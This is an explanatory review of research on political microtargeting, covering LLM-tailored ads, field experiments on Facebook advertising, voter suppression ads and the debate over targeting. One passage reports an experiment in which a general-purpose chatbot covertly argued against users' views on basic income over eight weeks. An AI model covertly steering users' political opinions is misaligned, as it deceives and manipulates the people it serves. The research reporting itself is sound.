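Language models remove one obstacle to tailoring, the cost of writing a separate message for every kind of voter. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Simchon and colleagues used them to fit political ads to readers' personalities. Across four studies, readers rated the better-matched ads as slightly more persuasive. Simchon and colleagues estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would lead 2,490 more people in every 100,000 to rate an ad above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale. Moving from the worst match to the best would lead 11,405 more to do so. They argue that shifts of this size could matter in a close election.

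But the scale measured how persuasive an ad seemed, and someone can find an ad convincing without changing their vote. Stafford plotted the study's data in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* and found that the differences between ads were far larger than the effect of personalisation. A campaign with limited time would therefore gain more by finding a better ad than by personalising one.

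Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than messages without personalisation. They ran seven small experiments with 1,788 participants in total, or about 255 each on average.

The largest test of tailored political messages from a language model found that tailoring did not make them more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked 8,587 people about their background and politics, and fed the answers to GPT-4 as they took the survey. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues. Some participants got a message tailored to their own traits, some got one tailored to the wrong traits, and some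 got a generic message written without any information about the reader. A control group provided the baseline. The table gives the effect of each kind of message in percentage points.

| Issue | Right traits | Wrong traits | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
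| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The generic message did significantly better than the tailored one on China and NATO, and there was no significant difference on the other two issues. Overall, generic messages did 1.4 points better, but this gap could be due to chance, and the results are also compatible with a gain from tailoring of up to about 0.9 points. Messages that used nine traits worked no better than messages that used one, and no single trait was more useful than the others. Tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or over than on younger people, but the researchers checked several such subgroups, so one difference could easily turn up by chance.

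Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The most persuasive argument on an issue may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may also represent the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or it may write as if every member of a group held the group's most common opinion, which could come across as stereotyped. In line with the third explanation, readers of tailored messages were 3 points more likely than readers of generic ones to think an AI had written them, though most people noticed little difference.

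*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment with GPT-3 that had a similar result. The model's messages changed people's attitudes, but personalised messages were only modestly more persuasive than a well-written generic one.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what tailored messages are compared with. GPT-4's tailored messages about NATO had more than five times the effect of messages tailored to the wrong traits. An experiment with only those two groups would have made tailoring look very effective, but the generic message had a larger effect than either. A message clearly meant for someone else can put a reader off, so much of the apparent benefit of matching may come from the harm done by mismatching.

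The outcome measures also differ. Simchon and colleagues asked people to rate the ads, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts asked people for their views on the issue. People may give a higher rating to an ad written in their own style without agreeing with it more.

How messages are matched to voters probably matters as well. Tappin and colleagues had evidence from thousands of viewers about which ad worked on whom. GPT-4 relied on a list of traits and its own assumptions, and received no feedback on whether its messages had worked. Matching may therefore help when a campaign has tested its ads on many people, but fail when a model writes to a stereotype.

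Tailoring can also add more when the best single message is weak, as it seems to have been for the immigration bill. GPT-4's generic messages were already strong on three of the four issues. Personality could be a better basis for tailoring than age or party, but studies of personality mostly use the weaker comparisons, so they don't show whether it is. The evidence best supports a modest gain from tailoring on some issues, mostly from matching one or two traits.

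Studies since 2025 have not changed this much. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested donation appeals, which matter to campaigns because so many of their ads ask for money. In each of two experiments, about 650 people read six posts from cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People or GPT-4.5 wrote the posts, which were generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to a different kind of person. Tailoring to the wrong person reduced donations in the first experiment, and tailoring to the right person increased them in the second. In both experiments, GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money than posts by people. The sums were tiny, so the results may not carry over to a $25 donation.

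Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether a pop-up warning protects people from political ads matched to their personality. In three studies, the matched ads remained more persuasive than non-targeted ads even with the warning. If this advantage is real, it does not seem to depend on people being unaware of the targeting.

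Two other studies suggest that broad appeal deserves more attention than matching messages to individuals. Meguellati and colleagues found that people liked personality-matched product ads from a language model about as much as matched ads from human experts, with 51.1% preferring the model's. When the ads used general techniques, such as citing an authority or saying that many others agree, 59.1% preferred the model's. The study did not compare tailored ads with generic ones, so it did not measure the effect of tailoring. LSE Impact Blog (2025) reports a nationally representative survey experiment on climate messages in Britain. The researchers concluded that campaigns can shift opinion with broad appeals and need not show different people different sides of a policy.

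### Ads compared with conversations

A chatbot can respond to what a person says, which even a tailored ad cannot do. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested the model in debates with people. When it had its opponent's demographic details, it was more persuasive than a human debater in about two-thirds of trials, according to Meguellati and colleagues. That figure reflects both the value of the personal details and the model's general skill at arguing. Larger experiments by Hackenburg and others, which Velez and colleagues quote, found that long conversations full of information were the most effective at changing political attitudes, so much of a chatbot's persuasiveness may come from how much information it can give.

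Conversations can also have far larger effects than ads. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue openly against people's views on universal basic income, and one conversation moved those views by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The average presidential ad in Hewitt and colleagues' archive had an effect of 0.8 points on the 100-point scale. This comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage, because people hold weaker opinions about basic income than about presidential candidates and the researchers paid participants to have the conversation.

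The main part of the experiment tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose assistant, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it. Over the next eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued against some users' views on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the single open conversation did (0.36). In a ballot on basic income, the open conversation would have moved 21 voters in 100. The covert version would have moved about 1 in 100, an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

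One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the covert group had seen the assistant mention it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant's home page, but by the end 40% had still not seen a mention. Low exposure cannot be the whole explanation, because even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, their opinion would have moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills appears to change opinion much less than a discussion of the policy itself. In a separate test, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it, and opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations.

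## What field experiments show about votes and turnout

Most of the tailoring experiments asked people for their views soon after they had read or watched a message. In field experiments, researchers show or withhold ads at random during a real campaign, and use official voting records where they can. The results therefore take into account things that a survey misses, such as people scrolling past an ad or forgetting it before election day.

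### How an ad can affect a result

An ad can help a candidate by changing a voter's choice, by getting a supporter who would have stayed at home to vote, or by discouraging an opponent's supporter from voting. Researchers often measure these effects in net votes, the change in the candidate's lead. A switch from the opponent therefore adds two net votes, while each of the other two effects adds one.

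An ad can also raise money or collect contact details, which the campaign then uses to win votes. If $1,000 of ads brings in $1,500 of donations, the campaign has $500 more to spend even if the ads changed nobody's vote. It may spend that money in another state, so an experiment that follows only the people who saw the ads would miss any votes won by that spending.

### Six weeks without political ads

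Allcott and colleagues tested the effect of removing political ads from people's feeds. In late summer 2020, Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users and 4.6 million Instagram users to take part in research. Of those who agreed, 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users were in the ad experiment. From 24 September to 3 November, Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of a random group on each platform and left a control group's feeds unchanged. For another group on Facebook, it removed only list-targeted ads.

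Meta replaced the removed ads with others, so participants saw as many ads as before. They knew that their feeds might change, but not that the study was about ads. After the election, participants answered a survey, and the researchers matched them to public records of voting and donations.

Most political ads in the control group's Facebook feeds were list-targeted. The share was higher for presidential ads, between 73% and 90% depending on which ads count as presidential. Presidential ads were more often for fundraising than for persuasion, and most went to the party's own side. Among Democrats, 92% of presidential ad impressions favoured their party, compared with 66% among Republicans. Independents saw the fewest political ads, and undecided voters saw fewer than people who had made up their minds.

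Allcott and colleagues think campaigns may have deliberately targeted their own supporters, given their heavy use of lists. That is likely for donation appeals, though Facebook's ad delivery could also have steered ads towards people who already liked the candidate. The ads people saw from the other party were most often meant to persuade. On Facebook, 74% of political advertising reached audiences that were between 40% and 60% male, while about 15% went almost entirely to one gender.

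The researchers measured nine main outcomes, including turnout, vote choice, opinions of Donald Trump, political knowledge, polarisation and trust in the election. Once they corrected for the number of tests, removing the ads had no statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes, on either platform or in either Facebook treatment. They also found no significant effects on vote choice or turnout among people likely to see a lot of political ads.

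The study rules out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on knowledge, polarisation and trust in the election. For comparison, graduates and non-graduates in the control group differed in knowledge by 0.67 standard deviations. The estimates for votes and donations are less precise. The table shows how seeing the ads, compared with seeing none, affected Facebook users who identified with or leaned towards a party.

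| Outcome | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Net votes for their party's presidential candidate, per 100 people | 2.0 | −0.2 to 4.2 |
| Turnout, percentage points | −0.9 | −3.2 to 1.3 |
| Donations per person | $0.96 | −$1.16 to $3.07 |

All three intervals include zero, so the ads may have had no effect. But the estimate for votes only just misses statistical significance, and the data are compatible with a gain of four net votes per 100 people, which would be large in politics. A gain like this might not show up in an average across all voters. If Democratic ads make Democrats more likely to vote for Joe Biden and Republican ads make Republicans more likely to vote for Donald Trump, the two effects largely cancel out in the national result.

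Allcott and colleagues write that they can rule out turnout effects above 0.0069 "percentage points", but they record turnout as 0 or 1, so this means 0.69 percentage points. This limit is based on people's own reports of whether they voted, while official records give the wider interval in the table. The researchers record vote choice as 1 for Trump, −1 for Biden and 0 for everyone else, so their limit of 0.027 for removing all ads means 2.7 net votes per 100 people.

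Removing only the list-targeted ads was associated with a rise in support for Trump of 2.7 net votes per 100 people. The researchers think this was due to chance, because removing every political ad had no such effect and opinions of Trump did not change. The shift also came mainly from people who would have seen few political ads anyway. The researchers made 27 comparisons (nine outcomes for each of three treatments). If these were independent, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about one time in six.

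The effect on fundraising is still uncertain. Using donation records, the researchers ruled out an increase of more than 0.49 percentage points in the share of people who gave. An increase of that size would still be enough to pay for cheap ads. They estimated that each dollar of presidential advertising brought in 69 cents, with an interval from a loss of 83 cents to a gain of $2.21.

Only about one in 200 of the Facebook users whom Meta invited completed the study's first survey. The researchers weighted the sample to match Facebook users on party, race, education and activity, but volunteers may differ from them in other ways. Meta paid for the research and employed ten of the authors, but the lead academics controlled the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

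### Eight months of ads for wavering voters

Critics often object that field experiments expose people to too little advertising. The pollster Mark Mellman compared them to studying the health effects of potato chips by giving one group a single chip. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues avoided this problem in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* by testing a whole campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on ads against Trump and for Biden in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Most of the ads were videos or promoted news stories.

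Using the kinds of scores that campaigns calculate from the voter file, Acronym chose people with Trump support scores between 30 and 70 and turnout scores between 20 and 80. It later dropped those whom its models rated as both attentive to politics and likely to have a degree. It withheld the ads from a random control group. Facebook matched about 60% of the names on the target list to accounts, and matched people received an average of 754 impressions each. That is about 21 a week, nearly as many as the average Facebook user in Allcott and colleagues' control group saw from all political advertisers combined.

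The researchers then checked the voting records of almost two million people. The estimated effect of the ads on overall turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden (scores of 30 to 40) and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump (60 to 70). The fall among Trump leaners could easily be chance on its own, but the 0.7-point difference between the effects on the two groups was barely statistically significant.

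There are two reasons for caution about that difference. The researchers had planned to compare voters by party registration, which was missing for 72% of them. They switched to Trump support scores after seeing early voting data, though before seeing final turnout. The effect was also concentrated in early voting, where it favoured Biden by 1.0 point; for in-person voting, it favoured Trump by 0.3 points. The ads may therefore have changed when people voted as well as whether they did.

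Acronym had also lost some of its records. An employee happened to have saved a list of part of the treatment group. The analysis covers only the kinds of people on that list, so it leaves out everyone over 55.

The experiment could not measure vote choice, so it is unclear whether the ads changed anyone's mind. Some people who leaned towards Trump may have stayed at home because they came to dislike him, or they may have liked him as much as before but lost enthusiasm.

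Winning votes through turnout alone was expensive, even on generous assumptions. Acronym spent about $2.68 for each person on its target list, or about $5,360 for 1,000 Biden leaners and 1,000 Trump leaners. Among those 2,000 people, the ads would bring four more Biden leaners to the polls and keep three Trump leaners away. If all seven supported the candidate they leaned towards, Biden would gain seven net votes at about $770 each. The cost per vote would be higher if some of them did not, and lower if the ads also persuaded people to switch.

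Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook ads in 2016 is unlikely to have changed turnout enough to decide the election. At $770 a vote, that spending would have produced about 200 net votes. This estimate excludes Russia's unpaid posts and would be too low if ads designed to stop people voting work better than Acronym's.

### Ads meant to keep people from voting

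*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) studied such ads directly and found a much larger effect. About 13,500 volunteers installed a tool that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers searched these for ads that called for an election boycott, gave false information about voting, promoted third-party candidates or attacked a candidate from the candidate's own side. They then matched the volunteers to voting records.

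Non-white voters in battleground states received more of these ads, especially in counties where racial minorities made up most of the adult population. After adjustment for 35 characteristics, including past turnout, 65.9% of people who had seen such an ad voted, compared with 67.8% of those who had not. The gap was 1.86 points overall but much wider in some targeted groups. It was 17.3 points among non-white voters in those battleground counties, though estimates for such small groups are imprecise.

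This study was observational, because nobody assigned the ads at random. Kim and colleagues argue that self-selection is not a problem, because people do not choose which ads they see. But Facebook chooses who sees an ad partly by their past behaviour, so people who saw the ads may already have been less likely to vote for reasons that the 35 characteristics do not capture. Kim and colleagues ran several checks for such a bias, including one using turnout in 2012, and found no sign of it.

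Their other comparisons are less convincing. Turnout was not significantly lower among people who saw the suppression ads than among those who saw only other political ads or those who saw no political ads. The difference was significant only when the researchers combined those two comparison groups. They also write that the effect amounts to about 4.7 million lost votes. That is 1.86% of roughly 250 million American adults, so the estimate appears to assume that every adult saw one of the ads.

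The study is good evidence that somebody aimed these ads at non-white voters, but its estimate of how many votes they prevented is weak. A gap of 17 points is hard to believe when the figure for Acronym's ads was 0.3 points, even though those ads had a different purpose.

### Why persuasion is difficult in a general election

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that campaign contact has, on average, zero effect on whom people vote for in a general election. The evidence is strongest for letters, phone calls and visits. They had fewer experiments on online and television ads, so zero was only their best guess for those.

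Kalla and Broockman argue that campaigning rarely changes votes in general elections because of what voters already know. By the last weeks, people have heard most of the arguments they care about and can infer much of the rest from party labels. Fewer Americans than before hold views that incline them towards the other party, so telling a Democrat more about a Republican's positions seldom wins a vote. They did find effects that lasted until election day in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, which have no opposing party labels.

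Contact many months before a general election often changed people's stated choice when researchers measured it straight away, but the effect faded before election day. The same methods usually stopped working closer to the election. A campaign that tests an ad in spring may therefore overestimate its effect in October.

The exceptions include campaigns that found groups of persuadable voters by running large experiments early on and using the results to decide whom to contact, much as uplift modelling does. In a short brief on the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that the canvassing organisation Working America gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations this way in one state's presidential race than by choosing people from polls, experience and intuition. The method did not find such groups in every election, and only a large organisation could afford it.

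In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 presidential campaign ads in 59 survey experiments between March and November 2016. The experiments included 34,000 people, some of whom saw a car insurance ad instead. On average, a campaign ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points. The effect on vote choice was not statistically significant. It was similar in size to the effect of the 2020 presidential ads that campaigns pretested with surveys.

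The researchers found no significant difference between attack ads and positive ones, or between battleground states and others. Democrats responded more to Democratic ads than to Republican ones, but Republicans showed no matching preference. The title slightly overstates how uniform the effects were. The researchers estimated that the ads' true effects on vote choice had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a few ads could have been several times as persuasive as the average, but they could not rule out that every ad had the same effect.

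Across the 59 results, only four effects on favourability were individually significant. One ad was a large success and three backfired. If journals had published only those four results, researchers might have invented theories to explain a pattern that was mostly luck.

Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one more ad in a year when people had already seen many. They point out that small effects could add up over a campaign or decide a close election.

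### The arithmetic of a close election

Allcott and colleagues turned their estimate into votes per dollar. The average participant who identified with a party saw 55 more presidential impressions from that party than from the other. At $25.10 per thousand impressions, these cost $1.39. The ads produced an estimated 0.020 net votes per person, so:

0.020 net votes ÷ $1.39 = 0.014 net votes per dollar, or about 14 per $1,000

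The interval runs from −1 to 30. The Cato Institute's brief on the study compares this with six votes per $1,000 for television, an estimate from earlier research by Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti.

Biden won Arizona in 2020 by a little over 10,000 votes. The table shows what a lead of 10,000 would cost at different rates.

| Estimate | Net votes per $1,000 | Cost of 10,000 net votes |
|---|---|---|
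| Facebook, central estimate | 14 | $710,000 |
| Facebook, top of the interval | 30 | $330,000 |
| Facebook, bottom of the interval | −1 | Impossible, because ads lose votes |
| Television | 6 | $1.7 million |
| Acronym's ads, through turnout alone | 1.3 | $7.7 million |

On the central estimate, a campaign could have won the state for less than a thousandth of the $1.6 billion spent on digital political ads that year. Spenkuch made a similar argument about television. Pavlus's *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time* reports that George W. Bush's campaign ran twice as many ads in Florida in 2000 as Al Gore's. Spenkuch calculated that with equal advertising, Bush would have lost about 2% of the vote relative to Gore and would therefore have lost the presidency.

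The Facebook calculation is much less reliable than it looks. Its interval includes zero, so the spending might have gained no net votes. The central figure also depends on which ads count as presidential. A narrower definition, based on who paid for the ads, attributes the same effect to less spending and raises the estimate to 37 net votes per $1,000.

It also assumes that extra ads work as well as the ones people have already seen. $710,000 would buy about 28 million impressions, enough to give half a million supporters the same 55 impressions as the people in the study. But voters in swing states were already seeing more political ads than other Americans, and an ad probably has less effect on someone who has seen 100 than on someone who has seen none. Coppock and colleagues found that ads worked about as well in battleground states as elsewhere, which is some evidence against a steep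 decline. However, they tested only one or two extra ads at a time, not a doubling of the budget.

The opponent can also respond. In an experiment, the other side does not know who is in the treatment group, so it cannot send those people extra ads. A campaign that suddenly spends $710,000 in Arizona is easier to notice. If the opponent spends the same amount with the same success, neither side gains.

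Facebook ads could still have influenced the result in Arizona. Biden's lead there was about 0.3% of the votes cast, while the study's interval for net votes is more than four percentage points wide. The study was far too imprecise to detect an effect of the size needed to decide the state.

### Elections and voters that the experiments missed

Allcott and colleagues removed ads only in the last six weeks, when most people had made up their minds. Ads earlier in the year may persuade more people, but Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that much of the effect fades before election day. But someone who votes in early October has less time to forget an ad from September.

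Voters also know more about presidential races than about any others. An ad could matter more in a race for county commissioner, where many people have heard of neither candidate, or in a country where party loyalty is weaker. Allcott and colleagues converted the results of several earlier field experiments into votes per thousand impressions. The intervals in the table are calculated from the standard errors they report.

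| Election | Net votes per 1,000 impressions | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2020 | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.75 |
| US state legislature, 2012 | 0.89 | −0.6 to 2.4 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014 | 0.70 | −1.8 to 3.2 |
| US House, Florida, 2018 | −0.38 | −16 to 15 |
| Berlin state election, 2016 | 0.92 | −0.4 to 2.2 |
| Mexican municipal elections, 2018 | 23 | −5 to 51 |

Most of the smaller contests have higher estimates than the presidential race, but every interval includes zero. The Florida figure comes from Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), who randomised ads by precinct and found a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. The ads received only about 1.1 million impressions, so scaling the result to 1,000 impressions per voter also magnifies its uncertainty. In Mexico, the ads contained information about how well the local government had performed. The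 estimate is more than 60 times the American one. This could be because the information was useful, because party loyalties are weaker there, or because of chance.

Averages can also hide a strong effect on a small group. Suppose a false claim about polling places reaches 1% of voters and stops a tenth of them from voting. Overall turnout would fall by 0.1 percentage points, too little for either Allcott and colleagues or Aggarwal and colleagues to detect reliably. Allcott and colleagues found no significant differences for undecided voters or for Black and Hispanic voters, but these groups are far broader than the audience a campaign can build from a list. Testing a narrow ad would require an experiment on the people it targeted, and an advertiser trying to mislead them has no reason to allow one.

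All these experiments also predate the larger models that now determine who sees Meta's ads. The effects could be bigger today if those models identify persuadable voters more reliably, or smaller if optimising for clicks and donations sends even more of the ads to people who already support the candidate.

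## The objections raised in 2019 and 2020, and the replies

If political ads on Facebook change few votes, as the field experiments suggest, some objections to microtargeting are much weaker. Objections about what campaigns do with people's data, or about whether voters can hear and answer each other's arguments, still stand.

The dispute peaked between autumn 2019 and the US election of November 2020. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cited "machine learning-based optimization of messaging and microtargeting", along with misleading information and deepfakes, to justify the company's ban on political ads. Ellen Weintraub, who then chaired the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces US campaign finance law, agreed with Dorsey about the problem but not the ban. In an article the Star Tribune carried in November 2019, she asked the other platforms to keep selling political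 ads but stop microtargeting them.

| Objection | Would it still apply if ads changed no votes? |
|---|---|
| The wider public cannot answer an ad it never sees | Yes |
| Candidates can promise different things to different groups | Partly: voters would still misunderstand the candidate |
| Ads exploit personal weaknesses | Partly: the attempt would still be manipulative |
| Ads discourage chosen groups from voting | Partly: the attempt would still be wrong, but nobody would stay at home because of it |
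| Campaigns can aim false ads at people likely to believe them | Partly: people could still come to believe something false |
| Campaigns ignore voters who are not worth targeting | Partly: missing the ads would matter little, but candidates might also neglect these voters' concerns |
| Campaigns use personal data without real consent | Yes |

### The public cannot answer an ad it never sees

Weintraub started from the Supreme Court's view that the main remedy for lies in politics is counterspeech, or public reply. Rivals and journalists can reply only to ads they know about. Weintraub's example of a microtargeted audience was single men aged 25 to 35 who live in apartments and like the Washington Nationals baseball team. If a campaign tells only these men something false about its opponent, the people who could correct it may never hear it. Weintraub added that campaigns would be more truthful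 if they expected the whole state to hear them. Ann Ravel, a former chair of the FEC, also argued that microtargeting prevents counterspeech.

One answer is that a rival can use Facebook's Ad Library to see what a campaign is telling people. Emily Sharpe of the Web Foundation, which campaigned for an open internet, thought this was not enough. *For a healthy democracy, Facebook must halt micro-targeted political ads* (Sharpe, 2020) gives the example of a Democratic Party ad that cost less than $100 and had fewer than 1,000 impressions. The archive showed the age, gender and location of its viewers, 31% of whom were women aged 65 or over, but not the criteria the party had used to choose them. A rival could therefore read the ad without knowing whom to send a reply to. Even if a newspaper corrected a false ad, the people who had seen it might not read the correction.

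Most political ads on Facebook cost less than $100, so many reach few people. But an ad aimed at a list of people can still be widely seen, because the list can be very long. Acronym's 2020 campaign against Donald Trump used a list to reach voters across five states, and its opponents almost certainly noticed it.

Campaigns have always sent private messages by post and telephone, which no public archive records. Weintraub accepted this and would have let them keep contacting voters through their own email, telephone and address lists. The disagreement is therefore about whether platforms should make it so easy to send such messages to strangers. The Ad Library makes lying in a targeted ad riskier than it was in 2016, but it does not give the public a practical way to rebut the lie.

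### Different promises to different voters

*Google and Facebook ‘considering ban on micro-targeted political ads’* (Hern, *The Guardian*, 2019) described a long-standing worry that candidates could present different platforms to different demographic groups. Sharpe gave an example from a review of Facebook's ad tools. A candidate could target unemployed people in one city who had "some high school education" and were interested in gambling, and send a very different message to high-earning graduates who had just started a new job and were interested in luxury goods.

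Suppose the candidate promises the first group higher benefits and the second group lower taxes. Each group hears a promise it likes but not the other promise, which would make it doubt whether the candidate can afford both. Both groups then vote without knowing the candidate's full programme.

The example shows what Facebook's tools allowed, but not that any candidate used them that way. Sharpe also pointed out that Trump's 2016 campaign ran 5.9 million ad variations in six months. Many of these were nearly identical, so the number is poor evidence that the campaign made conflicting promises.

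*Are microtargeted campaign messages more negative and diverse?* (López Ortega, 2022) compared microtargeted ads with other ads, using 4,091 Facebook ads from the 2017 elections in Germany and Austria and the 2018 elections in Italy and Sweden. Volunteers had installed a browser plug-in that recorded the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they saw them. López Ortega expected microtargeted ads to cover more topics, because a campaign can raise a minority concern without boring everyone else. He also expected them to be more negative, because opponents are less likely to notice an attack that few people see.

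The microtargeted ads covered slightly more topics than the others. The best estimate was three topics instead of two by one statistical measure, and six instead of about five by another. The two kinds of ads did not differ significantly in how negative they were, and most of both were positive. Sweden was the only country where most of the ads were microtargeted.

These results are reassuring about tone, but they provide little evidence about very narrow targeting. López Ortega counted an ad as microtargeted if it had even one targeting criterion, such as age or region, so an ad aimed at everyone in Bavaria would qualify. The results were similar when he accounted for the number of criteria. The volunteers were mostly readers of a few news outlets, and the measure of tone compared the numbers of positive and negative words, so it would miss an attack in neutral language.

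The study also did not test for contradictions. A party that advertises its pension policy to older people and its childcare policy to parents covers more topics without contradicting itself. That may even help voters, who learn what the party offers people like them.

Defenders of microtargeting point out that candidates have always said different things to different audiences. Sharpe conceded that this might be true, but argued that social media lets them do it faster, on a much larger scale and with far more precise targeting. Candidates also have a reason to be careful, because anyone who sees an ad can screenshot it, and López Ortega cites research by Hersh and Schaffner which found that voters can punish a candidate for a message meant for somebody else. Conflicting promises are a plausible danger, but nobody in this dispute produced good evidence that they were common.

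### Exploiting personal weaknesses

Sharpe's unemployed gamblers also illustrate a worry about manipulation. Weintraub wrote that it was easy to single out "susceptible groups" and send them misinformation. The strongest version of this objection is that advertisers use data about a person's habits to find a fear or a compulsion, then play on it so effectively that the person does not stop to think.

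The evidence does not support the claim that targeted ads override people's judgement. The ICO doubted the accuracy of Cambridge Analytica's models. Experiments with personality-matched ads mostly found modest gains, and ads that overrode people's judgement should produce larger ones.

However, none of those experiments tested ads designed to exploit debt, addiction or grief, and an average could hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people. Critics could also point to Carrella and colleagues' finding that warnings did not protect people from matched ads, but the same result would occur if people found the matched ads more relevant.

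Relevant advertising is hard to distinguish from exploitation. An ad offering gamblers a simple solution to their money problems could be exploitative, while one about a candidate's plan to fund addiction treatment could be useful to the same people. A rule that stopped campaigns from targeting gamblers would block both. Someone who thinks it is wrong to use a person's addiction to influence them, whether or not it works, may accept losing the useful ad.

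### Discouraging people from voting

In October 2016 a senior official in Trump's campaign told *Bloomberg Businessweek*, "We have three major voter suppression operations under way." According to CBS News' *Trump campaign talks about its "voter suppression" efforts*, the targets were young women, Black voters and white liberals who had backed Bernie Sanders.

A longer extract in The Week's *Trump senior official says campaign is actively trying to 'suppress' voters* shows that much of this happened in public. Trump tried to put off Sanders supporters by raising Hillary Clinton's leaked emails and past support for a trade deal in a televised debate. The campaign tried to put off young women by giving a platform to women who accused Bill Clinton of sexual assault. Only the effort aimed at Black voters was described as "below-the-radar". It used a 1996 remark in which Hillary Clinton called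 some young criminals "super predators". Political Wire (2016) quotes a passage about a cartoon of her making the remark, which the campaign planned to show to certain Black voters through Facebook "dark posts", visible only to the people it chose.

The word "suppression" covers both crimes and ordinary campaigning. It is illegal to intimidate voters or to conspire to trick people out of their vote. Kim and colleagues mention a Florida man convicted in federal court after he posed as the Clinton campaign and told people to avoid the queue and "vote from home". But a campaign may legally attack an opponent in the hope that the opponent's supporters lose interest. In Trump's case, critics objected to the choice of whom to discourage.

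In September 2020, Britain's Channel 4 News reported that it had obtained the database behind Trump's 2016 digital campaign, which held details of almost 200 million voters. According to the investigation by Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues, an algorithm had sorted voters in 16 battleground states into eight categories. One category, "Deterrence", included 3.5 million Black Americans.

| State | Black share of population | Black share of "Deterrence" |
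|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 32% | 61% |
| North Carolina | 22% | 46% |
| Wisconsin | 5.4% | 17% |

The label's meaning is fairly clear, because Matthew Oczkowski, the campaign's chief data scientist, said in 2017 that these were people "we hope don't show up to vote". It is less clear that the algorithm selected people because they were Black. In exit polls, 89% of Black voters chose Clinton, so any model that looked for wavering Clinton supporters would have picked many of them. It would be fairer to compare the category's racial makeup with that of Clinton's supporters than with that of the whole population. Still, a list can consist mainly of Black voters even if the model did not use race directly, and the campaign could see whom it had selected. CNN (2020) had not seen the data and could not verify the findings.

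There is less evidence about which ads these people saw. Facebook had no Ad Library in 2016, and Rabkin and colleagues accept that nobody can establish how the campaign targeted the group unless Facebook or the campaign releases its records. They saw a confidential document in which Cambridge Analytica wrote that the campaign had aimed the "Predators video" at African Americans and spent $55,000 on it in Georgia. The document contradicts Brad Parscale, the digital director, who had said he was "nearly 100 percent sure" that no campaign had targeted African Americans, but it does not show that the campaign used the "Deterrence" list to target them. According to a summary of The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020), an aide who had handled the 2016 data says the material went unused. The message was not secret either, since ads about the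 remark aired on television 402 times in October 2016.

The evidence that the list reduced Clinton's vote is even weaker. The Miami Herald's *How the Trump campaign used big data to deter Miami-Dade’s Black communities* compared the list with voting records. Between 2012 and 2016, turnout fell by 8.2 percentage points among Black voters marked "Deterrence" and by 6.9 points among all Black voters. About half of the county's Black voters were on the list, so turnout among the other half must have fallen by about 5.6 points.

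That leaves a gap of roughly 2.6 points, but ads may not have caused it. Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, and the model was designed to identify Clinton supporters who might not vote. If it worked at all, turnout among the people it picked would have fallen further even without ads. Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the paper that belief in such accurate targeting rested on hype from companies selling databases.

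Kim and colleagues' estimate that suppression ads reduced turnout does not fill this gap. Every such ad in their study came from a group that had not reported its campaign activity to the authorities, so the study did not measure the Trump campaign's own ads. It does show how others used Facebook's tools. Kim and colleagues write in a media brief that advertisers used "Martin Luther King Jr." as a targeting keyword to find non-white users. The most common type of ad called for an election boycott, according to Barncard's account for the University of Wisconsin, *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*. Minority users in the targeted areas received nearly ten times as many suppression ads as white people in white-majority counties outside the battleground states.

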